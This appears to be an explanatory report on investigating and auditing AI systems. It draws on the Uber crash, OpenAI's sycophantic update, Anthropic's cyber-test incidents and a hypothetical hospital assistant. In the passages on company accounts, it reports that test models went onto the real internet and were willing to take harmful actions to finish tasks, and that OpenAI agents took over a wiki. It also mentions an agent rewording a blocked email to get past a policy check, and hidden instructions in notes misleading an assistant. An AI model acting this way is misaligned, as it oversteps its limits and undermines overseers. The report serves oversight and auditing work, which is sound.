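Once investigators know the outcome, they can easily pick out the warning that turned out to matter. OpenAI concluded that it should have paid more attention to its expert testers. That may be right, but it depends on how often testers have similar doubts about good updates. Suppose 1 update in 20 is bad, and testers find something slightly off in 90% of bad updates and 40% of good ones. Out of 1,000 updates, they would flag 45 of the 50 bad ones and 380 of the 950 good ones. A company that blocked every flagged update would stop more than eight good ones for each bad one. It could instead test flagged updates more closely, which is much less disruptive than cancelling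 a release. OpenAI did not report how often its testers had raised doubts about updates that turned out well.

Claims about what would have prevented a failure are also uncertain. After the crash, Uber ran a simulation in which a newer version of its software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. By then, engineers had changed the software to allow for people crossing away from crosswalks and to keep an object's earlier positions. The simulation is good evidence that they had fixed this case, but little evidence of how the software would handle the next unfamiliar one. Anthropic similarly thinks its models probably would not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had made clear which systems were part of the test. It could check this by running the tests several times with each version of the prompt in a sealed copy of the environment, but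 it reported no such experiment.

Hindsight can also make one person's mistake seem more exceptional than it was. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. The operator was extremely distracted, looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. But between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's infrequent checks had identified 18 operators who broke its phone rules. The NTSB also cites research showing that people are worse at noticing an automated system's failures when it fails rarely, so some inattention was predictable.

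In a fault tree, the wrong prediction, the disabled braking and the distracted operator belong to the same minimal cut set, because removing any one of them would probably have prevented the crash. Investigators choose which one to call the cause according to the purpose of the investigation. Disciplining one operator would have left the other 253 in Tempe with the same task and software. The NTSB's recommendations concerned the company and its regulators.

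### Companies' accounts of their own failures

The Uber investigation shows the value of records that the people involved do not control. The operator told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data contained no such interaction, and a video-streaming service's records showed that her account was streaming a program. The NTSB depended on Uber for much of its data, but it checked Uber's record of the car's movements against data from the Volvo's own control modules and found the two consistent.

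No outside agency checked OpenAI's account of the sycophantic update in this way. The company first said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). The blogger Willison (2025) called the company's post "relatively thin". Three days after that post, OpenAI published the longer account, which described the testers' doubts and the decision to overrule them. Willison compared it to a good report on a service outage. The second version is more credible partly because it includes facts that embarrass the company. Readers still cannot check the weights of the reward signals or the results of the user trial.

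Anthropic's account of the compiler bug includes a short program that reproduces the original number-format mismatch, which outside engineers can examine. They cannot verify the 0.8% and 16% figures, which come from the company's own records, or the company's assurance that it never lowers the quality of answers to cope with high demand.

Anthropic's account of the cyber tests changed within six weeks. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models to behave as intended. On 9 September, it disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*, the company also named two recurring problems in the models' behaviour: the models had discounted or misread evidence that they were on the real internet,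 and they had been willing to take potentially harmful actions to complete a task.

Anthropic's first review missed the fourth incident because it left out a set of test records. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、AIモデル「Claude」による4件目の不正アクセスを発表* (2026) reports that staff found the gap while collecting records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic said it had rushed under pressure to publish and had relied too much on AI agents to search for the relevant records. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no further incident of similar or greater severity.

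The company also admitted that it had accepted Claude's stated beliefs at face value. In July it had written that the models believed they were in a simulation. Its main evidence was the reasoning the models wrote as they worked. Such reasoning is a single-model explanation and may not accurately reflect why a model acted as it did. If it is wrong, an investigator could blame the network settings for behaviour that has another cause.

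A company's account is generally most reliable where it admits a specific failure, since the company has little reason to invent one. Claims that no other failures occurred need much stronger evidence, because they depend on a complete search. Companies also choose what to disclose. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* carries a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had taken over a German-language wiki and other sites, an incident OpenAI did not disclose until Reuters published the story.

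Outside reviewers can help if they have enough access and freedom to publish. METR had only partial access to OpenAI's data when it wrote its 91-page report on the attack by the company's agents, according to The Business Times. METR negotiated broad access to records and staff for an initial eight-week investigation of the four incidents at Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends some limits on publication on the grounds that details of the company's safety work could help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets.

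METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which assess possible dangers from the company's models, differed in the information reviewers had and in Anthropic's control over publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers had extensive internal data and partly disagreed with the company, because they thought its models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact confidential information, but METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

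A later arrangement goes further, giving six METR employees access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish findings about incidents without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

Customers can check part of a supplier's account against their own records. If a hospital had run the same 100 test cases through Claude every day in August 2025 and stored the answers, it could have compared any decline in their quality with the dates Anthropic later published. The fault began on 5 August and at first misrouted 0.8% of requests, so on average fewer than one test case a day would have reached the wrong server. The hospital could probably have confirmed the sharp rise at the end of the month, but not the date the fault began.

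## What audits cover, and what auditors say they need

Auditors have to decide what to examine before they know what will go wrong, unlike investigators, who start with a known failure. Auditors who examine only the model can miss faults such as the creatinine result in the wrong unit or the instructions that turned 0.30 into "low risk".

### Ways to organise an audit

Raji and colleagues (2020) designed an audit for a company to run on its own systems. As Owotogbe and colleagues describe it, the auditors define the scope, study the system's context, collect evidence, test the system and then reflect on the findings. Because testing comes late, the auditors can choose tests that suit the system rather than start with whatever test is available. At the hospital, auditors who collected the documents first would find the leaflet that teaches nurses to read the top line, and could then test where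 the advice appears in each summary.

Mökander and colleagues (2023) divided audits of large language models into three layers: the organisation that develops the model, the model itself, and the applications that use it. One audit of a supplier and its model could serve hundreds of hospitals, but each hospital would still need an audit of its own application. The instructions that misdescribe the risk score belong to the application layer, because they exist only at this hospital. The auditors of the different layers need to exchange findings, because only the supplier knows what an update to the language model changed and only the hospital knows how nurses read the summaries.

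*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* adopts six targets for audits from a report by the US standards agency NIST. Auditors can examine whether a system still does its task well, whether its infrastructure works, how people understand and act on its outputs, how well it resists misuse and attack, whether it complies with law and policy, and how it affects society. According to the paper, how people understand and act on outputs is particularly hard to audit because there are no good benchmarks for it. The hospital could start by having nurses read old and new summaries of the same patients while an observer counts how often they would call a doctor for each version.

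An audit also needs a criterion agreed on beforehand. The same paper recounts the dispute over COMPAS, a tool used in US criminal justice to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS discriminated against Black defendants, because its rate of false positives (high-risk ratings for people who did not reoffend) differed by race. The developer answered that the tool was calibrated, so that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending in every group.

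Both can be right. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, and in each, 60% of those with high scores and 20% of those with low scores reoffend. In the first group, 75 people have high scores. Fifty people reoffend, and 30 of the 50 who do not had high scores, so the false positive rate is 60%. In the second group, 25 people have high scores. Thirty people reoffend, and 10 of the 70 who do not had high scores, so the rate is 14%. The scores are calibrated, yet the false positive rates differ by a factor of about four. An auditor who had not fixed the criterion in advance could report either result. Both sides in the dispute also analysed only the tool's scores, not what judges did with them.

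### Records that can settle a question

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that an auditor's defensible verdict on an agent's action states what the agent did, in what context, whether this complied with a given rule, who or what was responsible, and how well the record is protected against changes. Each part needs its own evidence. In one of the paper's examples, a log shows that an agent read customer records and then sent an email. The log omits that a policy check had blocked an earlier email, that the agent tried again with different wording, and that a person approved the second attempt. From this log, an auditor cannot tell an ordinary email from an attempt to get around the policy.

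They also prove that an auditor cannot determine whether a system complied with a rule if the rule depends on a field that is missing from every record that could settle the question. Suppose the hospital requires every summary to include all blood results that the laboratory filed more than an hour earlier. The trace lists the time of each summary and the results in it, but not when the laboratory filed each result. For any patient, the auditor cannot tell from the trace whether the summary complied, and more traces of the same kind would not help. The auditor could still find out if the laboratory kept the filing times in its own records.

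Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection for records. At the first and lowest level, anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace. At the second, the software can add entries but not delete or reorder them. At the third, each entry contains a hash of the previous entry, a short code calculated from its content, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. At the fourth, digital signatures let an outsider check the record without relying on the original system. Someone who controls an unsigned chain could still rewrite it from the start and recalculate every hash, and this would go undetected unless an outsider had kept an earlier hash.

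None of the approaches Nian and colleagues surveyed met all five conditions, and only two protected their records against undetected changes. Computing time does not seem to be the obstacle. In their tests, software that checked each action before it ran and wrote a protected record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible for a summary that a nurse will read minutes later. That figure does not include the cost of storing the records or paying people to examine them.

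### A survey of practitioners

In an October 2026 study, Owotogbe and colleagues compiled a list of what a robustness audit should include and asked practitioners to rate it. They searched three academic databases and Google Scholar, found 2,890 records, and kept 74 studies published between 2019 and February 2026. They derived 43 requirements from these studies and grouped them into 16 categories. Sixteen of these requirements concern people and organisations, such as who may decide that a faulty system stays in use. Another 22 concern audit activities and evidence, and five concern qualities of the audit itself, such as its cost.

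The researchers then invited 1,720 people found through GitHub and LinkedIn. They received 143 responses and used 128. Each respondent rated every requirement from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), which produced 5,504 ratings. Respondents agreed or strongly agreed in 81.2% of these ratings, were neutral in 12.9% and disagreed in 5.9%. A requirement counted as strongly supported if its median rating was at least 4 and at least 75% of respondents agreed with it. Of the 43 requirements, 41 met this standard. The table gives a selection.

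| Requirement for an audit | Respondents who agreed |
|---|---|
| Be compatible with the system's infrastructure | 88.3% |
| Check the quality of the data used in the assessment | 87.5% |
| Document risks, evidence and conclusions | 86.7% |
| Check failures across the layers of the system | 84.4% |
| Log the evidence needed to diagnose failures | 84.4% |
| Use explanations of the model to support the assessment | 80.5% |
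| Include an independent review | 75.8% |
| Apply training methods that make the model more robust | 73.4% |
| Involve stakeholders according to risk | 71.9% |

Respondents also wrote 586 usable comments, two-thirds of which led the researchers to refine a requirement. One respondent objected to "a conflation of auditing with engineering", so the final training requirement calls for auditors to assess whether a training method has worked, not to apply it. Others wanted audits to state what was out of scope, and warned against human reviewers who approve whatever the system produces.

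Two respondents pointed out that none of the 43 requirements dealt with models, data, software or services that an outside company controls. Owotogbe and colleagues added a 44th, which requires auditors to identify such dependencies, assess how a failure or change in them could affect the system, and state how limited access to them weakens the conclusion. For the hospital, the requirement covers the hosted language model. The researchers added it after the survey, so respondents have not rated it.

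The survey measured opinions, and nobody has yet tested the requirements in a real audit. Only 42 of the 128 respondents reported having worked on robustness auditing or assessment, and 57% were aged 18 to 24. Respondents rated statements that are easy to agree with, such as that audits should check data quality, and did not have to choose between them. The ratings would therefore be little help to an auditor who can cover only half of the list. With 128 respondents, the margin of error for a single requirement is about 7 percentage points even if the sample were random, so most of the ranking could be chance.

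Owotogbe and colleagues suggest a better test: have several auditors assess the same system, then compare the evidence the auditors request, the faults they find and the conclusions they reach. Giving the list to only some of the auditors would show whether it improves an audit. If the system contained planted faults, researchers could also count how many each auditor missed.

Research seems to pay less attention to the rest of the system than to the model. Owotogbe and colleagues cite 33 studies in support of the requirement to explain the model's behaviour, but only five for checking failures across components and five for keeping logs, although practitioners rated both at least as highly as explanations. These counts reflect what researchers wrote about, and the share of completed audits that look beyond the model could be different.

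In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) built a tool in which AI agents help people search for failures in a shopping assistant, and 71 people tried it. With the agents' help, the average success rate of participants' attacks on the assistant rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. But participants often made few changes to the agents' draft reports or to their judgements of what counted as a failure.

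The researchers then showed the results to four responsible-AI practitioners. In addition to a summary of the failures, the practitioners wanted to know which areas had been tested, since finding no failures in an area may only mean that nobody looked there. They also wanted to repeat successful attacks after a repair and to evaluate the auditing agents themselves. Four people are too few to represent the profession, but the comments that Owotogbe and colleagues collected include similar requests for reproducible results and clear scope.

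### What a system-level audit must cover

The contents of an audit follow from the claim that the auditor has to judge. The hospital claims that its assistant brings at least 90 in 100 deteriorating patients to a nurse's attention. To assess this, an auditor needs to know which parts can affect what the nurse notices, what those parts exchange, for which patients the claim holds and how long it will stay true. This leads to eight items:

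| Item | What it includes at the hospital | A fault it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| System boundary | Everything between the laboratory and the nurse's decision, and everyone else who uses the scores | The bed-planning office reserves the wrong number of beds after a change to the score |
| Components and versions | Both models, the instructions, the index, the filter and the leaflet | The index and the search use different embedding models |
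| Agreements at component boundaries | The unit, meaning, permitted range and maximum age of every value | Creatinine arrives in µmol/L |
| Permitted contexts | General adult wards, with a rule that excludes pregnant patients | A pregnant woman with a broken leg gets a score on a general ward |
| Traces | The inputs, outputs, times and versions behind each summary | A summary omits a dangerous potassium result |
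| Human procedures | How nurses read summaries, and what they do if they doubt one | Nurses miss advice in the last line |
| Changes that trigger a new audit | A new language model, a retrained score or a revised leaflet | An update causes negative flips |
| What the auditor did not examine | The supplier's servers, or night shifts | Managers apply the result to wards that nobody checked |

The developers' diagram would omit the bed-planning office. The auditor can find it by asking the hospital's IT department which accounts have opened the risk-score file in the past year.

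For the inventory, Owotogbe and colleagues mention software bills of materials, which list a program's components and dependencies, and an AI version that also covers models, datasets and configurations. Neither would normally include the leaflet, so the hospital has to add it by hand and give it a version number.

An agreement between components can be short. For creatinine, it might require that the value be in mg/dL and come from the laboratory's final report, and that the risk score reject any value without a unit. For the score, it might define 0.30 as a 30% chance of deterioration within 24 hours and give the average on an ordinary day as 3%. An auditor can check such agreements by fault injection, for example by submitting an invented patient record with creatinine in µmol/L. If the assistant produces a summary instead of an error, the system is not enforcing the agreement.

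To check the permitted contexts, the auditor has to look for patients who should have been excluded but received a score anyway. A random sample of scored patients would contain few pregnant women, so it is more efficient to start from the hospital's list of pregnant patients and see which have scores. This works only for contexts that somebody has thought to exclude. For other contexts, the auditor can report any group that is common among the scored patients but rare in the training data.

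Human procedures need more than a rule that a nurse must read each summary. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 30 experts in March 2026, argues that a person can oversee a system effectively only with the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures for escalating a problem. The nurse can call a doctor, so may have the power and authority. But the nurse sees only the final text, which does not reveal whether the retriever omitted a result three steps earlier. An auditor would therefore conclude that the nurse cannot guard against omissions until the summary shows the time of the newest result.

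Which changes require a new audit is a matter of judgement. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend reassessment at planned intervals and after important changes, and several of their respondents warned against repeating the whole audit after every small change. The inventory and the agreements help by showing what a change can affect. Correcting a spelling mistake in the hospital's leaflet changes nothing else in the inventory, but if the hospital rescales the risk score, the auditor has to recheck the language model's instructions, the threshold for requesting a summary, and the bed-planning office.

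### Stating what the audit left out

A record can be genuine and still cover less than its reader assumes. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) cites a company that checked 3,413 public web addresses for changes. It had to exclude 82 of them because the software might have read only part of the page. In 74 of those cases, the software stopped reading exactly at its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. A digital signature on such a record would be valid even though the record covers only the beginning of the page.

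Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that every record an audit relies on should include whether the observation was completed, which population it came from, and what the auditor excluded and why. If a record lacks this information, the auditor may draw conclusions only about the part observed.

Excluded traces can affect the failure rate more than the failures an auditor finds. Suppose an auditor requests 500 traces from the hospital, but 40 are incomplete. Of the other 460, five (1.1%) show a nurse overlooking a deteriorating patient. If all 40 incomplete traces contain the same failure, the rate is 45 in 500, or 9%. If none do, it is 1%. The auditor can report this range, but not the 1.1% alone, because traces may be incomplete for the same reason that summaries fail. For example, an overloaded server could cut off both.

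### Auditors that share components with the system

Hospitals may want to use AI agents as auditors, since agents can read every summary instead of a sample. But an auditing agent that runs on the same language model as the assistant may overlook the same mistakes. If an instruction hidden in a patient's notes misleads the assistant, it could easily mislead the auditor too.

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects: who controls the auditor, which components the auditor shares with the system, and who could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. Suppose the hospital's staff check the assistant with an agent that runs on the same language model as the assistant and relies on the supplier's ordinary logs. This audit would get 1 for control, 0 for shared components and 1 for evidence, so its overall grade would be 0. Appointing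 a government inspector would not raise the overall grade if the inspector used the same agent.

They borrow a formula from reliability engineering to show why adding more auditors of the same kind helps so little. Let γ be the probability that a shared component makes every reviewer miss a fault, and *q* the probability that one reviewer misses it for some other reason. Then *k* reviewers all miss the fault with probability

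γ + (1 − γ)*q*ᵏ

As *k* grows, the second term approaches zero but γ remains. Suppose the assistant's own checks miss 100 of 1,000 faults, with γ = 0.046 and *q* = 0.057. Adding a reviewer that shares the component leaves about 49 faults undetected, and adding more reviewers of the same kind cannot reduce that number below 46. One reviewer with the same miss rate but independent errors would leave 10.

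The value of 0.046 comes from an experiment with nine language models from seven families that acted as judges. Their errors were so strongly correlated that they carried about as much information as two independent votes. With *n* judges whose errors have a correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent votes is

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Two effective votes from nine judges imply a correlation of ρ ≈ 0.44, at which even a thousand judges would provide only about 2.3 effective votes. The judges were models rating the quality of texts, not the safety of a system. Ghanem and Al-Bander treat 0.046 as the highest value of γ that fits the result. The true value could be lower, in which case additional auditors would help more.

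They also calculate that an internal team with an agent from the same model family would find and report only 5.9% of certain faults that the system had missed. The figure assumes that 90% of the agent's misses have a shared cause and that the team reports 60% of what it finds. It illustrates how shared causes and incomplete reporting compound, but it doesn't measure any real audit. The grade doesn't measure safety either, because a completely independent auditor who asks the wrong questions would still get a high grade.

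Using a different model or a simple program that applies fixed rules helps. A program that checks a blood result's unit against the risk score's specification shares no learned component with the assistant. But it would still miss the creatinine fault if it read the retriever's message, which lacks the unit, instead of the laboratory's original report. The auditor has to take the data from a point before the fault could have occurred.

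Separate components can still fail on the same inputs. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program to the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, apparently because some inputs are hard for everyone. A doctor who reviews the assistant's summaries shares no software with it, but both may have trouble recognising the same rare illness.

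### Cost, secrecy and expiry

An audit with eight items takes more time and money than a test of one model. Owotogbe and colleagues accept that an auditor with limited money or time may test less, provided the auditor limits the conclusion accordingly. Some of their respondents also wanted the depth of an audit to depend on the risk. Some items take much longer than others. Writing down units and listing who reads a file might take the hospital a few days, while observing nurses on several wards could take weeks. The quicker checks would have exposed both the creatinine fault and the "low risk" summary, so a small hospital has reason to start with them.

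Much of this audit can be done without suppliers' trade secrets, because the instructions, the score's definition and the leaflet belong to the hospital. Suppliers may still object that an audit would reveal trade secrets. If a supplier withholds something, Owotogbe and colleagues want the auditor to state what is missing, use an alternative source if there is one, and explain how the restriction limits the conclusion. But if the supplier won't disclose which version of its model ran on a given day, the hospital can't reconstruct that day's summaries, however good its own records are.

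Patients have a stronger claim to secrecy than suppliers do. Jenkins and colleagues describe the paradox that a medical agent that could make a catastrophic error has to be auditable, but its audit trail may contain intimate details about patients. They suggest separate layers of records, role-based access, and different retention periods for routine data and for evidence that regulators need. The hospital could store the notes themselves under tighter control and let any auditor read the versions, units and filing times, which alone would reveal many faults between components.

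An audit largely expires at the next update, but the next audit need not start from scratch. Suppose a full audit takes 40 working days and the supplier updates its model six times a year. Repeating the full audit after each update would take 240 days, more than one auditor's working year. If the auditor spent five days after each update rerunning the regression suite and rechecking only the affected items, one full audit and six partial ones would take 70 days. The auditor may misjudge which items an update affects, so an occasional full audit is still necessary.

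*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* proposes treating an audit as continuous monitoring, which estimates the risk that a system has stopped meeting a stated requirement. An outdated conclusion would then mislead people for less time, but frequent checks create false alarms. If the hospital tests its claim every week and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it has a 93% chance of at least one in a year (1 − 0.95⁵²), assuming independent tests. Lowering the weekly chance to 0.1% reduces the yearly figure to about 5%, but detecting a real decline then takes more data or more time.

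### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act is the main law on these questions in the sources that auditors cite. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks, and to perform consistently on all three. Under Article 16, providers, the companies that put such systems on the market, must ensure that they meet these requirements. Owotogbe and colleagues explain that a breach can cost a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also requires record-keeping, technical documentation, human oversight and monitoring after release.

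These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). But under the EU's data protection law, a European hospital must already be able to show that it handles patients' data lawfully, fairly and transparently. Jenkins and colleagues add that EU law treats some medical software as a medical device, which has its own requirements.

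The 2024 text of the AI Act also requires a new assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk system. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Extending the hospital assistant to the maternity ward would probably qualify, because it changes who the system is for. An update to the language model might qualify, depending on what the provider had planned and whether the update affects accuracy or robustness.

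A new leaflet for nurses probably would not meet the legal trigger, even if it made them miss more warnings, because it leaves the software and its purpose unchanged. An auditor therefore needs a broader trigger. The Act also assigns duties to roles such as provider and deployer, and Jenkins and colleagues point out that these roles do not neatly match a workflow whose parts come from several companies. The hospital, its software developer and the supplier of the language model could each keep their own records in order without anyone checking that they all meant the same thing by "low risk".
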